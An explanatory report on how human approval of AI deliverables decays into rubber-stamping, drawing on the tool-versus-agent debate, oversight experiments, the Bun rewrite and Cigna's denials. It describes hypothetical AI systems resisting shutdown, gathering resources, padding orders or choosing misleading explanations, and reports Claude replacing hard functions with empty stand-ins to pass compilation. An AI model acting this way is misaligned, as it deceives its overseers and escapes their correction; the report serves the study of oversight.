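# Rubber-stamp review of AI work: when approving deliverables becomes delegating goals

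## Why a human decision between output and effect was thought to make AI safer

Rubber-stamp review is approval that no longer depends on whether the work is sound. Much AI work now goes through a process that encourages it. An AI system produces a *deliverable*, a bounded piece of work such as a draft letter, a code change, a purchase order or a plan, and a person decides whether it takes effect. For example, an engineer merges or rejects the code, and a manager sends or rewrites the letter.

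Organisations that have a person approve an AI system's work often call the arrangement safe because the system only makes proposals. Researchers set out the argument for that view in 2011 and 2012, for machines far more capable than any that existed then, and critics soon found weak points in it. The argument also holds only if the person makes a real decision. A reviewer who has hundreds of deliverables to get through, or who has learned that the system is nearly always right, can keep clicking "approve" long after they have stopped distinguishing good work from bad.

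### Two kinds of objective

A hospital might tell an AI system to "draft today's purchase orders" or to "keep the hospital stocked". On a quiet day, both instructions would lead to the same orders for gloves, saline and syringes, but they differ in what counts as success.

The instruction "Draft today's purchase orders" sets an *output-directed objective*, which a system meets by producing a good deliverable, whatever happens afterwards. Someone can judge the orders as soon as they are drafted by comparing them with the stock counts, the contract prices and the operating schedule. If the supplier's lorry broke down that evening, it would not change the result.

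The instruction "Keep the hospital stocked" sets a *world-directed objective*, which a system meets only when some state of the world comes about. The objective has no last step, so if the lorry breaks down, it goes unmet however sensible the purchase order was. A system that pursues it then has reason to do more, such as finding another supplier, persuading the wards to use fewer gloves, or ordering too much next week in case another lorry fails.

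Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, draw much the same distinction with pairs of instructions, such as "send this email" and "increase customer satisfaction". They also describe a case like the hospital's, in which a system manages a company's supply chain. The system might keep back-up suppliers to have more options in a disruption, favour having its own computing resources to respond faster, and resist shutdown in a critical period because downtime interferes with its objective. These steps help keep supplies moving, so the system could take them without wanting power in the human sense, and similar steps would help with almost any objective that extends into the future. An objective limited to drafting today's orders gives the system no such reason to take them, because computing resources gained tomorrow wouldn't help with that draft.

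### Karnofsky's tool and agent

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known early case for having AI produce outputs and letting people decide whether to act on them, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the post explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as people in all areas. As Karnofsky understood it, the Institute expected such a machine to maximise a utility function, a numerical score over possible outcomes, and hoped to make that function benign. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the function first, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can correct them along the way. He also thought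 the Institute had neglected a safer design.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The software scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. He argued that the software has no single quantity to maximise, so it has no reason to trick anyone into taking a particular road. He called software like this a *tool* and contrasted it with an *agent* by writing each as a two-step program.

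The tool and the agent both begin by calculating, from a data set D, which action A would maximise some parameter P. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, its probable intermediate effects, and which other actions scored well.

In an earlier email exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the difference between a tool and an agent is literally one line of code. Writing to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the Institute, Karnofsky sketched the tool as a loop. For every possible action, a prediction function forecasts the outcome from fixed data, and a utility function built from the user's request scores that outcome. The program keeps the best action found so far. When the loop ends, it runs a final command, *report*, on that action. All the intelligence is in the steps before this command, and an agent would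 have the same loop but end with *execute*.

Karnofsky was optimistic because programmers can choose the reporting version wherever the calculation is a separate step, as it is in nearly all modern software. He thought such a tool could be enormously useful, and he saw no reason to expect its summaries to be deceptive, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world. The same separation alarmed Tallinn. If one line of code turns a reporter into an actor, anyone can supply that line by connecting a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor and acts on the answers. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive the car unless someone connects it to the car, which he thought neither easy nor tempting. That reply is less convincing now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers.

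Tallinn also argued that groups with rival systems would be under pressure to cut the time each system spends idle, waiting for the next human interaction. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but thought it hardly relevant, since he expected whoever switched on such a system first to gain a decisive lead.

Karnofsky did leave room for human review to shrink, but only for proposals to collect data. Some people had objected that a tool may need more data to score its options well, and that collecting data is itself a kind of action. He answered that the tool could take its data as given and propose a way to collect more where that would help. Over time, its developers could experiment with giving it more autonomy in data collection, one domain at a time, letting it skip specific steps of human review once it was clear that those steps worked as intended.

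The reasoning applies to more cases than the permission does. It treats a good record as grounds for dropping a check, so it also covers a hospital whose draft orders have been right for a year. Still, Karnofsky was describing a deliberate change, in which developers pick out a step, test whether the process can do without it, and alter the program. When a clerk stops reading the orders, nobody else can see that anything has changed.

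### Yudkowsky's reply and the question it left open

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky later in 2012. Much of his reply defended the Institute's choice of work, but three of its points concern any arrangement where a person approves what a machine proposes.

The objective of a planning system is hard to state safely. Even "Show the user the best plan" is difficult to specify mathematically. A complicated plan has many possible explanations, so the program needs a criterion for choosing among them. If the criterion is how closely the user's beliefs will match the truth, the program has to model the user and predict what each explanation would lead them to believe, which is already planning about effects on a person. If the criterion is how well things turn out, the program can choose a false explanation whenever it leads to a good score. Yudkowsky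 passed on a reader's example of a badly chosen criterion. Someone asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program answers, with 99.999% reliability, that death is near and unavoidable. The patient gives up and dies, which meets the request because the disease is gone at no cost.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could verify the answers. If a chess computer such as Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a search tree of billions of positions. If a far stronger system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted. The designer could require the plan to be understandable, but would still have to say what a good explanation is.

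Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, took this point about explanations further. The most efficient plan for a large aim would seldom be labelled accurately. It would look like a list of errands: run this algorithm, fund that laboratory, send this email to that politician. A person judging the plan depends on the system's own summary, so the rule for what makes a good summary plays the role that the utility function plays in an agent, and it can go wrong in all the same ways. People cannot fix the rule by comparing sample summaries, because they do not know what is being summarized. The best remedy Armstrong could suggest was spot checks, and he gave them little weight as a security measure.

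Readers who commented on the post thought he had changed the subject, and their objection seems to point to the real disagreement. A program can score each plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out, then print the best one. Or it can score each possible printout by what would happen once a person read it. Only the second method rewards a seductive summary. Karnofsky had described the first, but Armstrong and Yudkowsky doubted that a capable system could produce useful, readable plans without also doing some of the second.

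Armstrong did credit the human step with one definite benefit, which comes from people carrying out the plan themselves and watching what happens. Suppose a plan begins by having Abdul killed, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could start on it directly. People following the plan for a tool would grow suspicious after a death or two and stop, even if the summary had disguised the plan's purpose. The plan would then fail, so there would be no reason for the tool to rank it highly.

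Yudkowsky also wrote that whoever decides to build a planning system of this kind should understand, on a technical level, what routing its plans through a human accomplishes. He admitted that he had tried to say more precisely what is gained, and how much, when a human "approves a suggestion" made by an AI, and had not got far. This report takes up that question, which arises wherever someone relies on an approval to make a system safe, whether the system is a superintelligent planner or one used in a purchasing office.

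### The hospital's purchase orders

The running example is an AI system that reads a hospital's stock records each day and drafts purchase orders. A clerk looks at each order and approves or rejects it. Approved orders go out to the suppliers automatically.

The arrangement resembles Karnofsky's tool, except that the hospital has already written the *execute* line and made it conditional on the clerk's approval. Google Maps only displays a route, so a driver who finds the road flooded can still turn round. The clerk reviews the order once, before anything has happened, and after the click no person carries it any further. This removes most of the protection that Armstrong found in people acting on a plan step by step.

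Two features help make this workflow safe: the system's objective is only to produce the order, and the clerk decides whether the order takes effect. Either can exist without the other, though people tend to treat them as one when they say "it only makes suggestions". *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes written in 2014 for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, separates two similar dimensions: how far a system acts on preferences about outcomes, and how far people have a continuing say in what it does. It raises the possibility of an "autonomous tool", which runs unattended without pursuing any outcome. A hospital would have something like this if its system drafted and sent each day's orders without a clerk. The opposite combination would be a system told to keep the shelves full but required to ask permission before every step.

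The two supports also guard against different faults. Suppose the system misreads a stock count and orders 4,000 boxes of gloves when the hospital needs 400. The mistake doesn't come from the system's objective, so ending that objective at the order doesn't prevent it. Only a clerk who reads the quantity will catch it. Now suppose the system makes every order 5% too large to build up a reserve against late deliveries, because its objective extends past the order to the stock on the shelves. Each order looks reasonable on its own, so a careful clerk might approve them all. Ending the objective at the order is the better protection against this fault, because the system then has no reason to build up next month's stock.

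Whether developers can build such a system is still an open question. The most formal recent attempt, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that estimates how probable statements are. Its training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that each update depends only on a fixed data set and prior assumptions, and nothing that the system's answers bring about in the world feeds back into training. This excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a system for reaching preferred future states. Any action comes from separate, auditable code around the predictor, and a guardrail withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm by more than a set threshold. The paper contains a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about how training behaves and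 how rare dangerous predictors are before training.

Two limits that Bengio and colleagues place on the result matter for the hospital. The result doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so the clerk would still have to deal with the 4,000 boxes of gloves. The guarantees also don't stop anyone from building the predictor into a system that does act, because they concern the aims that training might put into the predictor, not what a hospital connects to its output.

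Most working systems have no such guarantee, and their objective may extend past the output without anyone writing a new instruction. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, applies this doubt to Karnofsky's own example. Google presumably experiments constantly on Google Maps users to increase usage. Drivers act on the directions, traffic changes, and Google collects data on both. Viewed broadly, a product tuned this way pursues user traffic and advertising revenue, and the essay suggests calling it a "secret agent". That may be stretching the word, but a supplier that kept adjusting the hospital's ordering software according to how often the shelves ran empty would be doing something similar, even though the instruction on the screen would still read "draft today's purchase orders".

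The clerk's judgement might seem the more reliable safeguard, since it works whatever the system's objective turns out to be. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) still relies on such judgement. It recommends that AI systems with access to files, accounts and money keep planning separate from acting, offer a dry run where acting would be premature, and ask for explicit confirmation before steps that are hard to undo or that affect other people. Small, reversible steps can go ahead with little checking. In the hospital, the clerk might glance at an order for a routine box of gloves but look carefully at one for an expensive drug that the supplier will not take back.

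*Superintelligence 15* points out that consent has limits even when the reviewer is attentive. A preview of a large, complicated plan has to omit most details, and a system that is wrong about what people care about, and has no sign of its error, cannot identify which details to show. The notes concern plans on the scale of the future of civilisation. A purchase order is much easier to judge, because a clerk with the stock count can see most of what matters about an order for gloves.

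The time the clerk spends checking orders puts more pressure on the hospital. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that great capability could in theory exist without agency, but observes that economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight pushes towards autonomy. The essay on tool AIs explains the pressure with Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a decision takes, better software can't make the whole process more than twice as fast. If the hospital's system drafts an order in one second and the clerk takes thirty to check it, a faster system saves almost no time. The hospital could remove the clerk, but somebody would have to propose and defend that. It could also keep the clerk and let the check shrink from thirty seconds to three.

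## What makes an approval a real check

When a hospital clerk approves a purchase order, the approval is a check only if the clerk would probably have refused a faulty order. Neither the time spent nor the number of approvals is enough to establish that. A three-second look may be enough when the likely fault is an extra zero in the quantity, but thirty seconds may achieve nothing if the clerk doesn't know what the drug is for.

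### Catch rate and false rejection rate

A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of faulty deliverables they reject, and their *false rejection rate* is the share of sound deliverables they reject. Subtracting the false rejection rate from the catch rate shows how well the reviewer tells good work from bad. The difference is well above zero in *effective review* and close to zero in *nominal review*, or rubber-stamping, where a faulty deliverable is about as likely to be approved as a sound one. Medical researchers use the same calculation to rate diagnostic tests, which the statistician W. J. Youden suggested in 1950.

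Suppose the hospital's system drafts 1,000 orders, of which 20 are faulty. Clerk A rejects 16 of the faulty orders and 14 of the sound ones. Clerk B rejects 30 orders at random.

| Reviewer | Faulty orders rejected (of 20) | Sound orders rejected (of 980) | Approval rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A | 16 | 14 | 97% | 0.79 |
| Clerk B (on average) | 0.6 | 29.4 | 97% | 0 |
| Someone who approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
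| Someone who rejects everything | 20 | 980 | 0% | 0 |

A manager who tracks only the approval rate can't distinguish A from B, because both reject 3% of orders. A's catch rate is 16/20, or 0.80, and A's false rejection rate is 14/980, or about 0.014. B rejects faulty and sound orders at the same 3% rate. Four faulty orders go out to suppliers after A's review, and about 19 after B's.

A high catch rate doesn't prove much on its own, since rejecting everything would catch every fault. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models acting as overseers, a 99% catch rate came with the rejection of 58% of correct recommendations, a gap of only 0.41 between the two rates. The researchers also recorded whether each rejection named the requirement that the recommendation had broken, because a suspicious overseer can reject bad work for an unrelated reason. For example, a clerk might send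 back a mistaken order for 4,000 boxes of gloves because the supplier's logo looks odd, without noticing that the quantity is wrong.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured both rates in people. They showed 86 Python programmers a series of assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a short statement of what must be true of a program's output. The programmers rejected 49.0% of the incorrect assertions and 26.1% of the correct ones, a difference of about 0.23, which is better than Clerk B's but far below Clerk A's.

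The average hides two opposite ways of scoring zero: accepting most assertions, or rejecting most of them, whether or not they are correct. For a function that finds the elements two lists have in common, 10% of the programmers who saw the incorrect assertion rejected it, and 8% of those who saw the correct one rejected that. For a function about matching brackets, 82% rejected the incorrect assertion, and 82% rejected the correct one. Each figure rests on only a dozen or so answers, so the exact values mean little, but they show why a catch rate should be read alongside the false rejection rate.

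The difference does mix two things that psychologists like to separate. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, distinguish *sensitivity*, how well a person can detect errors, from *response bias*, how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. They take both terms from signal detection theory. In its standard version, the evidence of a fault follows one bell curve for sound items and another, further along, for faulty ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks:

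d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For Clerk A, d′ is about 3.0. A stricter clerk with the same d′ could catch about 19 of the 20 faulty orders while sending back about 64 sound ones. That raises the difference from 0.79 to 0.87, although the stricter clerk is no better at telling faulty orders from sound ones, and the hospital may not think three more catches are worth 50 more needless rejections. The simple difference is still enough to tell real review from nominal review, because it is zero exactly when d′ is zero.

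A reviewer's accuracy varies from one job to the next. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) measured how well people checked matches proposed by face recognition software. Reviewers were worse at spotting false matches at settings that let more of them through. Likewise, how well a clerk catches wrong quantities may be a poor guide to how well the same clerk catches wrong doses.

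The difference also counts every fault equally. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. If Clerk A's four misses were all drug orders that could injure a patient, 0.79 would make the clerk's review look better than it was. The hospital would do better to calculate the difference separately for dangerous faults.

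### What a reviewer needs

These rates show how well a review works but not why. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what has to be true of a person whose oversight reduces risk. They give four conditions:

- *causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- *epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what to do about it;
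- *self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it out;
- *fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job properly.

On their account, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. In a purchasing office, these conditions mean that the overseer needs information, competence, time, independence, and the power and motive to refuse.

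The clerk needs to see the stock count and the operating schedule as well as the order. Gaube and colleagues add that the overseer must also notice the information on the screen and interpret it correctly. An explanation written by an AI system may not help. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, comments describing the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. When a comment left out part of what an assertion required, people were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment.

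Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because a competent person is just more likely to meet the conditions already in it. A hospital choosing a clerk should still assess competence separately, because a clerk who can't interpret a stock count can't use it. General experience may be a weak guide to competence. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice with assertions predicted accuracy. The form of the work seemed to matter more, since people did better when they could compare an assertion with the documentation clause by clause.

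Catching a fault also tends to take longer than missing one. Programmers who correctly rejected an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who wrongly accepted one spent 97. Sterz and colleagues note that extreme time pressure can take away power as well as knowledge, if the chance to overrule a system passes before anyone can act. Review also requires attention, which may fade over a long session even when the clerk has enough time for each order.

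An independent reviewer has some way to reach a judgement other than relying on the system's own output. Sterz and colleagues describe how people who see a machine's answer first selectively notice evidence that fits it. A clerk who sees "4,000 boxes" before looking at the stock count may start thinking of reasons why the hospital might need 4,000. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, concludes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts an output as valid mainly because an automated system produced it.

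Reviewers can have formal authority to refuse but be unable to use it in practice. According to the EDPS, Poland's job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear rules on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. An adviser in one of those offices could have recognised every wrong classification without changing any of them. It is therefore safer to calculate the catch rate from the decisions that took effect than from what the reviewer thought.

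A reviewer with all of this may still have no reason to refuse. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data with welfare claims to find overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but their targets rewarded the number of notices sent, and many processed them without proper review. Making reviewers answer for their decisions can help, though Sterz and colleagues warn that it can also backfire. A reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand.

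In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checking for these needs with a checklist, which is simple but may be ineffective, and testing people at work, which takes far more resources. A recent experiment gives some reason to distrust checklists. Its participants had the requirements in front of them, tools for testing the work, full authority to change it and as much time as they needed to be satisfied with it, but they still missed most of the faults that nothing pointed out to them.

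### The "Looks Fine to Me" experiment

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and an AI coding agent to write the code. The agent's edits went straight into the file. Participants could read and change the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They had to pass automatic checks before handing in each task, and were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

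The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had a *silent defect*, meaning it broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. In the other two it visibly failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Each participant did one task of each kind, saw the results, and then did another three.

In one silent defect, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a gym member's total. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then have been zero.

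Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that their code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues separate three things that people usually treat as one under the name "oversight". *Perceived oversight* is the reviewer's own opinion of how careful and successful the review was. *Behavioural oversight* is what the reviewer observably does, such as reading the code or running extra tests. *Effective oversight* is whether the reviewer found the defect and fixed it.

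People's confidence barely indicated whether their oversight had been effective. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better indicator (4.14 against 3.49), mainly when compared with the same person's usual rating.

Visible activity was also misleading. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks, but often this was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk connected with the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They misread that evidence in five cases, recognised the defect in the other 30, and fixed it in 26. Two more defects were fixed in other ways. A manager watching the screens would have seen extra checking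 in about nine cases out of ten, but the defect was fixed in only about four.

A clerk's job is easier in one respect, because rejecting an order doesn't require fixing it. The catch rate would rise to about 45% if it included the four defects that participants recognised but failed to fix. The paper doesn't report how often participants wrongly rejected correct code, so it gives only one of the two rates needed to calculate the difference.

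The most striking result is also the least certain. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a failure makes people more careful and that a single success may be enough to undo the effect. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% to 75%, though the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. Across the whole experiment, people also did about equally well on silent defects before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

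More data supports the improvement between rounds. The catch rate rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw their first results. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognised defects more often. Practice may explain part of this, and short laboratory tasks with planted faults may be a poor guide to how people review a large program at work.

### Where the definition is hard to apply

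Suppose all 1,000 of the hospital's orders are sound and the clerk approves every one. The catch rate is undefined because there were no faults to catch, and the record would look the same whether the clerk was excellent at spotting faults or never read the orders. To tell which, someone has to wait for faulty orders or plant some, and see how the clerk handles them. A precise estimate takes many faulty orders. Even Clerk A's 16 out of 20 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

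Approving every draft order can be the right decision if the drafts are always right, but the approvals themselves are no evidence that they are, because a clerk who has stopped reading will also report a long run without faults. The evidence has to come from careful checks. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates that after 352 such checks without a single fault, one can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.85% of the drafts are faulty.

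A clerk who reads every line of a chemotherapy order but can't tell a normal dose from a lethal one is also giving the dose only nominal review. Even if the clerk works hard, this is rubber-stamping, because the effort doesn't make the patient any safer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that anyone approving an AI agent's steps has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would and keep track of the agent's whole plan. Many approvers can't. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the catch rate was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, yet the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. These figures are rough, since the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they seem at odds with Kaufman and colleagues' finding that experience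 made no detectable difference.

The same clerk may be very good at spotting a wrong quantity, so it makes more sense to call a review effective or nominal for a particular kind of fault than to give one verdict on the person. But a single click on "approve" covers both the quantity and the dose.

A reviewer who checks only whether automatic tests pass is harder to classify. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If the hospital's software flags 15 of the 20 faulty orders, and the clerk rejects whatever it flags and approves the rest, the process catches 75% of the faulty orders, which may be respectable. But the software caught all 15, and the clerk caught none of the five that it missed.

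To measure what a person contributes, one has to look at the deliverables that have already passed the tests. The clerk adds nothing to these, and the hospital could get the same protection by letting the software block flagged orders itself. A clerk who had chosen the tests, knew what they left out and checked that part by hand would add something. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did something similar after noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters. The participant tested this, and the code failed.

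The last case is the clerk who knowingly skips orders that don't matter much. Lijo offers a simple model of when this is sensible. Let q be the chance that a draft is faulty, κ the average time it takes to find a fault if there is one, R the time needed to repair it, and c the time someone will lose later if it gets through. At the start, checking finds faults at a rate of q/κ per minute, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore saves more time than it takes only if q is greater than κ/(c − R).

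Suppose 2% of the hospital's orders are faulty, a fault takes two minutes to find on average, and a repair takes five. If a wrong order for gloves takes an hour to sort out, the threshold is 2/55, or 3.6%, so the clerk should skip the check. If a wrong order for a scarce drug wastes 50 hours, the threshold falls below 0.07%, and under the model the clerk should check for nearly seven minutes.

A policy of approving glove orders without checking them is sensible, but each approval is still nominal, and a record that shows the same tick for the gloves and the drug hides the difference. The policy also depends on estimates that may be wrong. Lijo calculates that a worker who thinks faults are ten times rarer than they are will look faster but lose time overall, because somebody has to deal with the faults that get through. The clerk also has to guess the stakes before reading the order, and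 a fault can change them. An order for gloves looks equally unimportant in the queue whether it is for 400 boxes or 4,000.

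## How volume and fatigue thin out checking

A clerk who skips glove orders on purpose has at least considered how much a mistake would matter. Other reviewers skip orders because they arrive faster than anyone could read them. A clerk with six hours for checking has nine minutes per order if the hospital's system drafts 40 a day, but only 18 seconds if it drafts 1,200. That change can happen gradually, without anyone deciding on it, as more wards start using the system while the rule that a clerk approves every order stays the same.

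### When orders arrive faster than the clerk can read them

Suppose again that 2% of orders are faulty and a fault takes two minutes to find on average, with each extra second of looking as likely to reveal it as the one before. The chance of finding a fault within t minutes is then

1 − e^(−t/2)

This gives a catch rate of 99% for nine minutes, 78% for three minutes and 14% for 18 seconds.

An overloaded clerk can let a backlog build up, refuse the excess, check a sample, skim everything, or hand some of the reviewing to another AI system. The table compares these choices for a day with 1,200 orders, 24 of them faulty. For simplicity, the clerk in this example never rejects a sound order after reading it.

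| What the clerk does | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 120 orders for three minutes each and leaves 1,080 waiting | 78% (of those read) | 0% | 0.78 |
| Reads 120 and rejects the rest unread | 98% | 90% | 0.08 |
| Reads a random 120 and approves the rest unread | 8% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Skims all 1,200 for 18 seconds each | 14% | 0% | 0.14 |
| Reads only the 60 orders that a second AI system flags, for six minutes each | 71% | 0% | 0.71 |

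A backlog keeps the review good but makes the orders late. After five days, 5,400 orders are waiting, which would take another 45 days to read, and the wards need their saline before then. The hospital could instead cap the system at 120 drafts a day. That also keeps the catch rate at 78%, but it gives up most of the speed the hospital wanted from the system.

Rejecting the unread orders is as bad as approving them, because neither rule separates faulty orders from sound ones. A random sample does at least show roughly how many orders are faulty. The clerk can also choose the sample by risk. If drug orders are a tenth of the total but contain half the faults, reading only those raises the catch rate from 8% to 39%.

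Skimming beats random sampling in the table only because the clerk starts looking for faults immediately. If it takes 15 seconds to open an order and find the stock count, skimming leaves three seconds for the check and catches only 2.5% of faults, while sampling still catches 7.5%.

Skimming can also find only a limited number of faults. If the number of orders doubles from 1,200 to 2,400, the clerk finds about 3.5 faults a day instead of 3.3. The number missed rises from about 21 to about 45, while the number of recorded approvals doubles.

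The second AI system does well in the table because the 71% is based on the assumption that it flags 18 of the 24 faulty orders. The clerk never sees the other six. If both systems rely on the same wrong stock count, the second may miss exactly the orders the first got wrong.

 

### The Bun rewrite

Software engineers already face this problem on a much larger scale. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun runs JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner, who created it, was the only engineer supervising the work. The original was 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner merged a change that added 1,009,272 lines, and by July 2026 the Rust version had about 780,000.

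Suppose an engineer can read 400 lines an hour carefully enough to find mistakes. Reading 780,000 lines would then take 1,950 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Even at 2,000 lines an hour, it would take 390 hours, and there are only 264 hours in 11 days. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take more than three hours to read at the slower rate.

Sumner left most of the checking to automatic tests and other instances of Claude. Bun already had a large set of tests written in a third language, so they could also run on the new version. On one platform, they made almost 1.4 million checks. At least two other instances of Claude looked for bugs in each piece of translated code. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. One of them noticed that the new code would free memory while another library was still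 using it, a bug the compiler had accepted.

Sumner himself focused mainly on the process. He tried it on three files before running it on all 1,448, read over the translation guide, and watched the output for problems. When Claude got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program himself, and compared a lot of the new code, but not all of it, with the old.

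The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that worked before. The team has fixed them all, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Nobody knows how many faults remain, so nobody can calculate a catch rate. More reading might not have caught some of the 19, because several came from lines that look almost identical in the two languages but behave differently. In one case, Rust removed a check from the released version, including a step inside it that the program needed.

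Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is an insider's account of a success. Gergely's article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, adds that the method needs an extremely robust set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the program very well. A hospital doesn't have a million tests to check whether an order is right, so if its clerk reads one order in ten, the other nine may get no check at all.

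### Cigna's batch denials

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna have approved decisions much faster than the hospital's clerk did. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a joint investigation with The Capitol Forum. Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to prepare some of these rejections.

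The software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays. If they don't, a proposed denial goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims. This proposed denial is the deliverable, and the doctor can stop a faulty one by refusing to sign it.

According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of review. At three minutes per claim, it would have taken 15,000 hours. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor, who said 50 claims took ten seconds.

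Cigna's volume problem differed from the hospital's because the savings depended on doctors spending very little time on each claim. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim than to review it. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review would probably have cost more than that. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said manual review would have required hiring many more medical directors.

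Cigna disputes much of this account. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Its website says that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that it takes place after treatment, so nobody is refused care. According to Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company says a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors consider the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.

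Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because a doctor can rubber-stamp the output of any software. The more important facts are how many of the proposed denials were wrong and how many of those the doctors refused to sign. The published figures include neither, so they show that review was very fast but not how often it caught errors. If the codes nearly always settle whether a denial is correct, a quick signature may do little harm.

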